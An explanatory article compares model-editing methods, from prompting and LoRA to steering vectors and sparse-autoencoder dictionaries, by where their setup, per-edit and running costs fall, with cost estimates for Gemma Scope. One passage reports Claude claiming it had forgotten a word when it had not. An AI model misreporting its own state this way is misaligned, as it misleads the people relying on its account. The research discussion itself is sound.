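# Comparing model-editing methods whose costs fall upfront with methods whose costs fall on each edit

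## The methods and where their costs fall

Model editing means changing a trained language model's behavior, or the factual claims it produces, without training a new model from scratch. Developers edit models to replace outdated facts, stop unwanted behavior or steer the output towards a topic. Some methods require a lot of preparation on a particular model before anyone can make the first edit, but little work for each edit after that. Others need almost no preparation but require data, computing time and checking for every edit. Comparing the two fairly is difficult and depends on knowing what each method does and when it requires work.

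### Activations and edits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step from one layer to the next as

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is a token's vector after layer $l$, $a^{(l)}$ is what the layer's attention part adds using information from earlier tokens, and $m^{(l)}$ is what its feed-forward part adds. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's output vector. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations, which vary with the input. The weights, the learned numbers that the layers use to compute $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$, stay the same until someone edits them. An edit can therefore act on the input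 text, on the activations while the model runs, or on the weights.

In cost comparisons, an edit is one intended change to a model's behaviour or knowledge. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, judge an edit by three criteria: the model answers the edited case correctly (reliability), it also answers rephrasings of that case correctly (generalization), and its unrelated answers don't change (locality). Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, use the example of changing Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball. The edited model should give the new sport however the question is worded, and should still give the same sport for Kobe Bryant. The edit also fails if the model just repeats the word "baseball".

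Edits to behaviour are less precisely defined. "Make the model mention baseball" applies to any prompt and has no single correct reply, so someone has to judge whether the reply mentions baseball, still answers the question and reads well.

### Changing the input or the weights

Prompting changes only the input. A person or another language model writes an instruction, such as a request to work baseball into the answer, and software places it in front of every query.

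Full fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the wanted behaviour and adjusts all the weights. The result is a second model as large as the first. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and train a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide, so together they hold far fewer numbers than $W_0$. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, this cut the file saved for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Once training ends, a developer can add $BA$ into $W_0$ permanently, and the model then runs exactly as fast as before. *BaLoRA* (2026), which presents a Bayesian variant, describes LoRA the same way. However, Hu and colleagues point out that a server cannot easily process queries for several different merged edits in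 one batch.

Fact editors skip most of the training and solve for the weight change directly. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method of Meng, Bau and colleagues, treats one feed-forward weight matrix as a lookup table, in which a key vector $k_*$ standing for the subject retrieves a value vector holding what the model knows about it. A short optimization finds a value that makes the model state the new fact. A formula then writes it into the matrix:

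$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

$\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between the new value and the one the matrix currently returns. $C$ summarizes the keys that the matrix ordinarily receives, and it keeps the change from disturbing other facts more than necessary. MEMIT, the successor method, spreads thousands of facts over several layers at once, using a statistic similar to $C$ that is computed in advance. Both methods take each request as a subject, a relation and an object, so they can accept "Michael Jordan plays baseball" but not "mention baseball".

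### Changing the activations

Steering changes a model's activations during each run and leaves its weights unchanged. It relies on the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, so that moving a vector along the "baseball" direction makes baseball more prominent in the output. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) find much better support for the claim that some concepts are represented this way than for the claim that all are.

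The simplest way to find a direction is difference-in-means. An engineer runs the model on texts that contain the concept and texts that do not, averages the activations of each group, and subtracts:

$$w = \text{mean}(H^+) - \text{mean}(H^-)$$

The result is a steering vector $w$. To use it, software replaces each activation $h$ with $h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. No training takes place, but somebody must find an $\alpha$ large enough to change the output without ruining the text.

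Representation engineering is the broader practice of reading concepts from a model's activations on contrasting inputs, then using them to control the model. Its standard reading technique, linear artificial tomography (LAT), subtracts the activations of paired inputs and keeps the direction along which the differences vary most. ReFT-r1 instead uses gradient descent to learn one vector per concept, which both detects the concept and steers the model towards it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods. Training rewards the model for producing the example replies while the vector is active, and penalizes weak, scattered detections.

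All of these begin with a concept someone has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), also called a dictionary, begins with none. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions out of a very large set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from the AI company Anthropic, and the largest had about 34 million directions. The encoder computes how active each one is, and the decoder rebuilds the activation $x$ from them:

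$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each pair of an encoder row $e_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$ makes up one latent. Training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The left-hand term penalizes reconstruction error, and the right-hand term makes the code sparse by penalizing activity. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.

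A freshly trained latent has a number and no name. People or language models label it afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it. To steer with it, an engineer can add $d_i$ to the activations like any steering vector, or clamp the latent, which means holding $f_i$ at a chosen value $c$. Templeton and colleagues clamp inside the reconstruction and put back whatever part of the activation the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Algebraically this comes to

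$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

so clamping is also vector addition, with a strength that adjusts to how active the latent already was.

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) shows how similar several such methods are by fitting them into one scheme of encoding, editing and decoding. In this scheme, a linear probe (a classifier trained to detect one concept) is a dictionary with a single entry. A latent and a steering vector are therefore much the same in use, since each is a direction and a strength. They differ in how people find the direction, which accounts for most of the difference in cost.

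Hypernetworks also shift work upfront, since a hypernetwork is a network trained once to output edits. Yao and colleagues describe two that output weight changes. KE (Knowledge Editor) predicts the change for each new fact, while MEND computes an ordinary fine-tuning gradient and transforms it into a better update. A hypernetwork can also output a steering vector, as the more recent HyperSteer does.

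### Setup, per-edit and running costs

Setup cost covers the work done once on a given model before the first edit. Per-edit cost covers the work each edit takes, including data, search, training, tuning and checking. Running cost is what an edit adds to each query or token once it is in place. The total is the setup cost, plus the per-edit cost times the number of edits, plus the running cost times the number of queries or tokens that use the edits.

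| Method | Setup cost | Per-edit cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | Writing and testing an instruction | Extra tokens to process with each query |
| Full fine-tuning | None | Examples, training all the weights, checking, storing a whole model | No extra computation, but each edited copy occupies its own memory |
| LoRA | None | Examples, training a small addition, checking | None if merged; a little if kept separate |
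| Difference-in-means | None | Contrasting examples, averaging, strength search, checking | One vector addition per token |
| Representation engineering (LAT) | Little; a prompt template can serve many concepts | Contrasting inputs, extracting a direction, strength search, checking | One vector addition per token |
| ReFT-r1 | None | Contrasting examples, training one direction, strength search, checking | One vector addition per token |
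| Sparse autoencoder | Collecting activations, training the dictionary, labelling latents | Finding a latent, strength search, checking | Adding or clamping one latent per token |
| ROME | Choosing a layer and computing its key statistics | A short optimization and a formula for one fact, checking | None |
| MEMIT | The same for several layers | A short optimization per fact, one joint update for the batch, checking | None |
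| Hypernetwork | Collecting example edits, training the hypernetwork | One use of the hypernetwork, checking | None for a weight change; one vector addition per token for a steering vector |

Checking appears in every row because no method guarantees that an edit worked. The large entries in the setup column are the dictionary and the hypernetwork, and the case for them depends on amortization, which means spreading the setup work over all the edits that use it. Templeton and colleagues make this argument for dictionary learning, which they call "a one-time cost that produces millions of features", after which finding the right latent usually takes one or a few prompts, whereas a steering vector may need its own dataset for every concept.

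Their evidence that a dictionary reduces the data needed is weak, though. For seven concepts where clamping a latent already worked, they built steering vectors from the same few examples they had used to find the latents. Two vectors steered about as well as the latents, and five did not steer usefully. Choosing only concepts on which the dictionary had succeeded biases the test towards the dictionary, and they judged the outputs by eye. They also say that vectors built from more data might do as well or better.

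### One edit by three methods

Suppose an engineer wants the model to mention baseball.

A dictionary requires setup work before any edit can be made. A team runs the model over a large body of text, records the activations at some layer, and trains the autoencoder, probably more than once to settle its size and learning rate. A language model then writes labels for the latents. For an edit about baseball, the engineer searches the labels, or gives the model a sentence about a shortstop and lists the latents that respond most strongly. The engineer then has to pick out the relevant latents from the list. When Templeton and colleagues did this for the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five latents included one for the bridge itself, but also ones for the word "bridge" in several languages and for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A baseball search might likewise turn up latents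 for sport in general or for team names, and a contrasting sentence about basketball would help to exclude some of them.

The engineer next chooses how strongly to clamp the latent. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest observed value made Claude describe itself as the bridge, while values around a hundred times the maximum typically make a model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. The useful range varies between latents, so the engineer tries several settings and reads or scores the replies. Each edit therefore requires search, tuning and checking, and running the edited model requires a small intervention at every token. If the dictionary has no usable baseball latent, the engineer still needs another method after doing the search.

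A steering vector doesn't need the setup. The engineer collects replies that mention baseball and replies that do not. Wu and colleagues used 72 of each per concept and had a language model write the positive ones. The engineer runs the model over both sets, averages the activations for each, and subtracts the second average from the first. The engineer then tries a range of strengths and checks the results much as before. Nearly all of this is per-edit cost, because it has to be repeated for a second edit, say for chess. Wu and colleagues did share their negative examples across concepts to save money, which spread that small part of the cost over many edits. The running cost is again one vector addition per token.

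LoRA can start from the same data, but it needs only the replies that mention baseball. The engineer picks a rank and a learning rate, trains $A$ and $B$, and checks that the model still answers the question. In the AxBench setup, LoRA had no strength setting to adjust after training, so an adapter that made the model mention baseball too much would need another training run. These are all per-edit costs. Once merged, the edit adds no computation to a query, but a developer who wants it for only some users must keep the adapter separate or run two copies of the model.

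How the dictionary compares with the steering vector on the baseball edit depends on whether the engineer counts the work of training the dictionary. Counting it makes the dictionary look far more demanding, because the engineer has to train millions of latents for one edit, while the steering vector needs only 144 short examples and a subtraction. If the dictionary is already trained, the edit seems to take almost no work, because one sentence about a shortstop replaces a whole dataset. In *EIS XIII*, a critical review of the Claude dictionaries, Casper (2024) objected that nobody had shown them to be competitive with other ways of editing a model. In the discussion under the post, Casper granted that the upfront computation makes such a comparison "non-straightforward", but maintained that dictionaries still need baselines.

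## Choosing the question: whose budget, which edits, what counts as success

The two sides in the dispute over the Claude dictionaries were asking different questions. Templeton and colleagues had already trained three dictionaries and expected each to serve many purposes. Casper, answering comments under *EIS XIII*, was thinking of an engineer who wants the best tool for a particular change. A correct answer to one question can mislead someone asking the other, so anyone comparing the methods needs to choose a question before measuring costs.

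### The amortization argument

Suppose the setup costs $S$ and each edit after that costs $c$. Over $N$ edits, the average cost of an edit is

$$\frac{S}{N} + c$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, so a dictionary eventually becomes the less costly choice, as long as its $c$ is lower than the other method's cost per edit and the edits turn out equally well. This is the reasoning behind the claim that dictionary learning is a one-time cost. The arithmetic is sound, but whether a dictionary costs less in practice depends on the real values of $S$, $N$ and $c$.

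"One-time" means once per layer of a given model. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, and an engineer who wanted to intervene at another layer would probably need a new dictionary. $S$ is also not a fixed amount that yields a complete dictionary. Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding all of them in every layer would take much more computing than training the model did.

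$N$ is the number of edits that people actually make, so "millions of features" doesn't mean millions of edits. If users request 50 edits, $N$ is 50, even if the dictionary has 12 million working latents. The largest dictionary had roughly that many, because about 65% of its latents were dead, meaning that they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. Many of the working latents also divide up one idea. For example, a single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponds to eleven narrower ones in the largest.

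The argument also assumes that the alternative is expensive, because each new steering vector could need its own dataset. That assumption has weakened now that language models can write the data. Wu and colleagues had one write their training examples for less than $0.00006 each, so 144 examples cost under a cent. For a concept like baseball, a dictionary therefore saves very little on data. These figures leave out the strength search and the checking, but a dictionary edit needs those too. Collecting data probably still costs a lot where a language model can't write convincing examples, or where people must verify each one.

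Templeton and colleagues directly compared steering vectors with latents on seven concepts. They built each vector, usually from only one or two examples, and tuned its strength by hand. The vectors worked about as well as the latents for gender bias and agreement, but failed for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine.

This gives someone who already has a dictionary and only two examples a reason to try the dictionary first, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone should train one. The dictionary was trained on an enormous number of activations before the test, while the steering vector had only one or two examples. With the same budget, the steering vector could have had far more data, since one dollar buys more than 16,000 examples at the price Wu and colleagues paid.

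Templeton and colleagues wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the advantage matters in practice. They expected dictionaries to be valuable mainly for revealing useful abstractions that nobody had thought to look for.

### The first objection

One commenter under *EIS XIII* asked whether the steering examples already counted as a practical task. Casper replied that they were good experiments but did not show that dictionaries could compete. First, the examples were "under a streetlight", meaning they were picked from where it was easy to look. Casper said a better experiment would start with a predetermined set of edits, such as one from Meng and colleagues' work on factual associations, and then try to make them with a dictionary. Second, the paper did not compare its edits with a baseline.

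The streetlight complaint is fair for the seven concepts, since the dictionary succeeded on all of them. But Casper's suggested replacement would introduce its own bias. Meng and colleagues edit single facts, whereas clamping a baseball latent to change Michael Jordan's sport would also push answers about Kobe Bryant towards baseball. A dictionary used this way would therefore fail a test designed around what fact editors do well. Fixing the list of edits in advance stops people from choosing them after seeing the results, but the list can still favour one method.

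The complaint about baselines is slightly overstated. As another commenter pointed out, the paper did compare latents with another method, in "a brief interlude in the appendix". It would be fairer to criticize the baseline as weak.

Casper granted that the upfront computing makes a comparison difficult, but it affects only some of the questions. Researchers can test whether a latent steers as well as a steering vector without counting the computing used to train the dictionary. They need to count it only when they ask whether the dictionary was worth training.

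Wu and colleagues ran the quality test in 2025. They used Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained and released for its Gemma 2 models, and drew 500 concepts from the labels for each of four layers. The dictionaries steered less well than prompting, fine-tuning, ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means, even though the design favoured them. Every concept was the label of an existing latent, and the comparison did not count the compute used to train the dictionaries. Their loss under these conditions is stronger evidence than a win would have been, because spreading the setup over more edits cannot improve the quality of an edit.

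*Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to this benchmark, argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines after all. It treats a dictionary as a set of linear probes "without known labels". If that is right, a test that chooses latents by their labels measures the labelling as well as the directions, and a bad label can make a good dictionary look useless. The benchmark's result still matters to engineers who have to rely on those labels, because they would have the same problem.

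### Builder or adopter

A builder pays to train the dictionary, but for an adopter who downloads a trained one, that cost is already sunk. The two can therefore use the same measurements and correctly reach opposite conclusions about the methods.

In this invented example, a team wants to make 100 edits. Training and labelling a dictionary costs $20,000, after which each edit costs $10 for search, tuning and checking. A steering vector needs no setup but costs $60 per edit. The two methods work equally well on every edit and add the same running cost.

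| Who is paying | Edits | Dictionary | Steering vectors | Cheaper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| One team that builds the dictionary | 100 | $21,000 | $6,000 | Steering vectors |
| One team that adopts a released dictionary | 100 | $1,000 | $6,000 | Dictionary |
| Ten teams together, including the builder | 1,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | Dictionary |

The third row is the one that matters to a funder, or to a company deciding whether to train a dictionary for all its departments. It also shows that a dictionary can be a bad purchase for the team that builds it but a good one for everyone combined. A builder may count other people's edits if helping them is part of the purpose, but if only the builder's own budget matters, those edits don't recoup any of the $20,000.

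The same organization can be both an adopter and a builder. A company that trained a dictionary last year to study its model is an adopter when it decides how to make an edit today, because it has already spent the training money whichever method it picks. It is a builder again when it decides whether to train a dictionary for its next model. A low cost per edit with an existing dictionary does not show that training another is worthwhile, because that figure leaves out the cost of training.

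Adopters should also check whether somebody has already released the steering vector they would otherwise build, because comparing a downloaded dictionary with a vector built from scratch counts the work of making only the vector. Wu and colleagues published collections of ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means directions as large as an SAE dictionary. An engineer can download a direction from these collections without generating examples or training anything. In the invented example, if using a downloaded direction also costs $10 for search, tuning and checking, the adopter's two options cost the same.

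### Where the list of edits comes from

A tester can take the edits from the dictionary's own labels, from a benchmark designed for another method, or from changes that users or developers have asked for. Using the labels excludes any edit for which the dictionary has no latent, which makes the dictionary look more complete than it is. A benchmark designed for another method can favour that method, as the Michael Jordan example shows. Actual requests are best for deciding which method to use, and the tester should write them down before anybody searches the dictionary.

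Interpretability research shows how much the selection of edits matters. Researchers in that field often try to find the circuit, or set of connected parts, that a model uses for a particular task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "streetlight interpretability" for the habit of picking tasks that are easy to define and study. It notes that attempts on arbitrary circuits have gone less well, so the published successes make the work look easier than it is. There is no obvious reason to expect edits chosen in the same way to be more representative.

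Fixing the list of edits may seem unfair to dictionaries, since their main advantage is supposed to be finding things nobody had thought of. A case from Templeton and colleagues suggests a way around this. They asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed it had, although a model of this kind cannot forget a word that way. They looked at which latents were active just before the reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped it to twice its maximum value, Claude revealed the word and said it could not forget it.

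A list of wanted outcomes lets each method reach them by any route, so an unexpected latent counts in the dictionary's favor if it helps. Someone could easily have listed "stop the model from claiming to forget things" in advance, but would probably not have listed the concept "internal conflict". Other methods might also succeed, since clamping a latent for openness and honesty produced an accurate answer too, and an engineer might well have thought of building a steering vector for honesty. The seven comparisons with steering vectors didn't include this case, so this example of discovery has no baseline.

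The list should also include a rule for edits that a method cannot make. If the dictionary has no usable latent for an edit, the tester can record a failure, or can let the engineer use another method and count the resources it uses as part of the search. Dropping the edit from the list at that point would bring back the streetlight problem.

### Matching a score or getting the most from a budget

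We can compare methods by setting a standard of quality and asking which meets it for the least money, or by setting a budget and asking which achieves the most. Researchers on data selection take the second approach when they count the work of choosing training data against the same budget as the training. The two approaches can favor different methods. Suppose prompting succeeds on 80 of 100 edits for $500, while LoRA succeeds on 95 for $5,000 and can't be done acceptably for less. Prompting is the cheaper choice if 75 successes are enough, but only LoRA qualifies if the application needs 90. A team with only $1,000 should choose prompting even if it would prefer LoRA's results.

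Publications often do neither. Wu and colleagues kept their training sets small, partly so that the supervised methods would need few enough resources to be practical alternatives to SAEs, and then compared scores. This makes the supervised methods easy to compare with one another, but they still use different amounts of computing. Fine-tuning a whole model on a set of examples takes much more than averaging activations over it. The comparison also leaves out the computing used to train the SAE. The ranking shows which method steered best under the benchmark's conditions, but not whether the improvement justifies the extra resources.

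Whichever standard a tester chooses, they have to compare the method with alternatives that people would really use. Sharkey and colleagues rank this among the most demanding tests of an interpretability method. Using a method to achieve an engineering goal is one way to check an interpretation, but achieving the goal competitively is harder and requires "fair comparisons against relevant baselines on real-world tasks" that nobody has cherry-picked. They warn that if researchers show only that a method is useful, the field may drift towards methods that work in the best case and on simple tasks.

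The contributors to the review calling for stronger baselines include Casper and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who ran the comparison with steering vectors in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The review is a synthesis and, by its own account, doesn't necessarily represent any one contributor's views. Still, Lindsey's participation suggests that critics weren't the only ones who saw a need for stronger baselines.

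The review also covers removing hazardous or private knowledge from a model, a task that researchers did not invent to test dictionaries. Sharkey and colleagues report that, as of early 2025, interpretability methods that do this by changing activations had not produced competitive results. This finding covers only one kind of edit, so it is weak evidence about edits that affect whether a model mentions baseball.

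### One edit, many edits or a research programme

Anyone making a claim about a single edit must count the whole setup cost toward that edit, unless the cost is already sunk. A builder who needs only one change will almost never have a reason to train a dictionary for it. If the claim covers a known number of edits, the setup cost can be divided by that number, but the number should be stated because a builder can't interpret "cheaper per edit" without it.

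Some claims are about the value of a research programme. Another commenter under *EIS XIII* thought the criticism too strong, because knowing whether interpretability methods keep working on larger models is important. Independent researchers could run some of the missing tests later, but they could not run the scaling experiment. This is a good defence of the research, but it has no bearing on whether an engineer should use a dictionary to make an edit.

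Before the paper came out, Casper published ten predictions about it, including one about a proof of concept for a useful task and another about removing a harmful behaviour competitively. Casper judged that the paper had achieved the proof of concept but not the competitive removal, and wrote that research on SAEs was not misguided.

Claims about a programme are hard to refute because its supporters can blame any poor result on immature methods, but they are easier to judge when somebody says what would have to change. For the invented dictionary above, a builder with 100 edits would need the setup cost to fall from $20,000 to below $5,000, or would need many more edits to make. Sharkey and colleagues also suggest using interpretability to do things that would be difficult or impossible without it, which they consider among the most promising possibilities. A dictionary used this way wouldn't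 have to be cheaper than a steering vector, but someone would still have to try the steering vector and show that it fails.

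## Measuring the setup cost

The dictionary in the invented example cost $20,000 to train and label, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Real setup costs are harder to state because researchers report them in different units, leave out different items, and often include work that the edits didn't need.

### What each unit hides

Papers usually give computing costs as arithmetic operations, GPU-hours, wall-clock time or dollars.

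A count of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on the machine, so it suits theoretical comparisons, but it leaves out the time the machine spends waiting for data. A dictionary is a shallow network, so it finishes each training step quickly and then needs more data. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe how they trained Google DeepMind's dictionaries for Gemma 2. They had to read more than a gibibyte per second from disk to keep one training run on the 9-billion-weight model busy. A slower disk would have lengthened the training without adding any operations.

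GPU-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one runs. They include time the chips spend waiting, but they count an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one. Wall-clock time is how long the team waits, but it doesn't show how many chips were running.

Setup time in hours can be misleading unless the hardware is also given. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, put the preparation for the fact editor MEMIT at 36 hours on one GPU for GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model. Yao and colleagues needed just over 36 hours on three GPUs to train SERAC, a fact editor that answers questions about edited facts with a separate small model. MEMIT therefore took 36 GPU-hours and SERAC more than 108. The GPUs were also of different types, so even GPU-hours don't show which editor needed more arithmetic.

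Computing, storage, language-model calls and staff time can be added together only in dollars, but a dollar figure depends on the date, the discount and whether the team owns its chips. The figure is much more useful when reported with the quantities and prices behind it, because a reader can then replace an old price with a current one. A full report therefore gives the number of operations or the GPU-hours (with the model of GPU), the elapsed time, and the dollars.

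### What goes into a dictionary

A team that builds a dictionary has to run the language model to collect activations, store them, train the dictionary, search for good training settings, and label the latents. Gemma Scope is the best-documented large example. It covers every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 models, at three places in each layer, and a few layers of the 27-billion-weight model. The main release has more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million latents in total. There are more than 2,000 dictionaries if you count the versions with different levels of sparsity.

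Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much computing as it took to train GPT-3, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Google DeepMind (2024) put the same computing at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the computing used to generate that model's distillation labels. Both percentages are hard to interpret without converting them into operations.

**Activations.** Running a model forward takes roughly two operations per weight per token. A model with 9 billion weights therefore needs about $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ operations to process 8 billion tokens, a typical amount of text for these dictionaries. One run produces activations at every layer, so all the dictionaries for a model can share it.

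Each activation at one place in the 9-billion-weight model is a list of about 3,500 four-byte numbers, so eight billion activations take up about 100 tebibytes of storage. The team needed about 17 pebibytes to store activations from every place in the two smaller models. They calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them once more. But if they had known the exact training settings in advance, generating activations as needed would have looked better, so some of the storage spending went toward being able to experiment with those settings.

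In the team's example, a dictionary with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds to process a batch on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Training on 8 billion tokens, at 4,096 tokens per batch, requires about 1.95 million batches, so training one such dictionary would take about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours.

The team trained several dictionaries at each place to offer different levels of sparsity, so the total is much higher than 400. They also rescaled the activations to a standard size so that settings found at one layer would work at others, which probably avoided a separate search for each layer.

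### Gemma Scope in dollars

In 2026 Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher and co-author of AxBench, estimated the cost of repeating the training of Gemma Scope. His calculation starts from a comparison with GPT-3.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Operations to train GPT-3 | Known figure | $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Operations to train Gemma Scope | 20% of GPT-3 | $6.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
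| Operations per second on one chip | Peak of $2 \times 10^{14}$, half of it used | $1 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Chip-hours | Operations divided by speed | 175,000 |
| Cost | $1.20 to $2.00 per chip-hour | $210,000 to $350,000 |

The first assumption to check is the 20%. Lieberum and colleagues wrote "over 20%", so the operations are a minimum.

The assumed speed is more doubtful because Potts based it on a newer chip, the TPU v5e, doing 16-bit arithmetic, whereas the team trained most of the dictionaries on TPUv3 chips and used 32-bit precision. Potts pointed out that, because of the 32-bit precision, the assumed speed could be too high and the cost estimate too low. If each chip did half as much work for the same hourly price, the estimated range would double to between $420,000 and $700,000.

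Assuming half of a chip's peak speed seems reasonable for large dictionaries, since the team measured 50.8% in the example above. Small dictionaries probably reach a lower percentage because they spend relatively more time moving data onto the chip. The hourly price is a blend of cloud rates, and a company that owns its chips would have different costs.

Most of these errors would make the estimate too low. Potts is a critic of sparse autoencoders, but the assumptions mostly flatter them.

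The estimate also leaves out the compute for generating activations and the cost of storing them. Running all three Gemma models over 16 billion tokens would take about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, only 2% of the training compute. Storage could be a large expense. At an assumed cloud price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, 20 pebibytes would cost about $450,000 a month, more than the top of Potts's range. The team's finding that storage is much cheaper than regenerating activations must reflect its own infrastructure, and a team that rents disks should redo the calculation.

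Someone who wants to steer at one layer can train one dictionary instead of 2,000. At Potts's hourly rates, the 195 chip-hours for one large dictionary cost between $230 and $390. Running the 9-billion-weight model to supply its activations would add $480 to $800, or less if the run stops at the layer of interest. The total is roughly $700 to $1,200, before storage, failed runs, labels and staff. This estimate is rough, partly because it applies one price to two kinds of chip, but it is hundreds of times smaller than the cost of the suite. Counting all of Gemma Scope as the setup cost of a single edit would include research on layers that the edit never touches.

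Running the language model takes more compute than training a single dictionary but less than training the whole suite, because thousands of dictionaries share a few runs of the model.

Newer suites are larger. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers all layers of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, and adds models that span several layers. One of the suite's download pages, Google DeepMind's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists dictionaries for both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned version of each model. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data for the project, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and trained over a trillion dictionary weights. Those two figures aren't enough to repeat Potts's calculation, because the amount of computing also depends on how many tokens each dictionary was trained on.

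### Labelling the latents

The headline figures for Gemma Scope cover computing, storage and dictionary size, but not the labels that an engineer searches to find a term such as "baseball".

When a language model labels the latents, the cost is the number of latents times the tokens per latent times the price per token. There is no standard price, but at a hypothetical 2,000 tokens per latent and $0.50 per million tokens, labeling each latent would cost a tenth of a cent.

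| What to label | Latents | Cost at $0.001 each |
|---|---:|---:|
| One small dictionary | 16,384 | $16 |
| One large dictionary | 131,072 | $131 |
| All of Gemma Scope | 30 million | $30,000 |

On these assumptions, labelling is a minor part of the setup cost, but it is worth including because a longer prompt or a more expensive model could easily multiply it by ten. Checking the labels adds to the cost. In a common test, a language model uses the label to predict which texts will activate the latent, which requires more calls for every latent. Using people instead would be far more expensive, since at one minute per latent, a small dictionary would take one person 273 hours.

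A team can avoid most of this by labelling latents only when somebody needs them. It can also skip labels and choose latents by testing what they do.

### A dictionary for medical reports

Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, took the second route with RadVLM, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They wanted fewer clinical errors, such as findings that aren't in the image or findings that the report misses. Their account is unusual because it separates the items on the bill:

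| Item | GPU-hours |
|---|---:|
| Collecting activations | about 6 |
| Training ten dictionaries | under 1 |
| Finding latents that affect errors | about 20 |
| Total | about 27 |

Training took so little compute because the dictionaries were trained on very little text. The team collected activations from 3,000 reports of at most 512 tokens each, or about 1.5 million tokens at most. The Gemma Scope dictionaries were each trained on at least 4 billion. The small sample may also partly explain why between 77% and 85% of the RadVLM dictionaries' latents in the four steered layers never activated.

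Finding useful latents took much longer. For each of the four layers, the team picked about 500 latents whose activity differed most between good and bad reports. They switched off each latent in turn and had the model write reports for 100 held-out images, roughly 200,000 reports in total, to see whether errors rose or fell.

Those 20 hours of screening may not be a setup cost. The screening looked for latents that affect errors in X-ray reports, and an engineer who wanted RadVLM to write shorter reports would have to screen again. Counted that way, setup took about 7 GPU-hours and the first edit about 20. If the same screening results serve several edits, for example one for each type of error, it makes more sense to count the screening as setup. Either way, it should be counted only once. The total also leaves out the later search over steering strengths and numbers of latents.

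Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compare their 27 hours with about 350 for training the same model by reinforcement learning. The comparison of hours is reasonable because both used recent high-end GPUs, but Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe the improvement from steering as moderate relative to what fine-tuning or reinforcement learning delivers.

### The same dictionary, trained differently

The training method can affect setup time as much as the amount of text does. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) timed four methods on one A100 GPU, using the same billion tokens of text for each.

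| Method | GPT-2 Large | Pythia-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 2.1 hours | 4.8 hours | 8.2 hours |
| Sparse-to-sparse learning | 3.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 12.3 hours |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 6.2 hours | 18.2 hours | 34.4 hours |
| End-to-end sparse autoencoder | 8.4 hours | 24.8 hours | 50.0 hours |

A plain autoencoder only has to reproduce the activations, while an end-to-end one also has to keep the language model's predictions the same when its reconstruction replaces the real activation. Each training step for the end-to-end autoencoder therefore runs the rest of the language model and sends gradients back through it. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the feed-forward outputs of several layers. Sparse-to-sparse learning, the team's own method, trains the latents in one layer to predict those in the next.

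The end-to-end version takes six times as long to set up as the plain version, but it disturbs the model's predictions less. On Gemma-2-2B, replacing activations with its output disturbed predictions by 0.046 on the team's measure, against 0.083 for the plain version. That improvement may not justify the extra hours for an engineer who only wants to steer the model.

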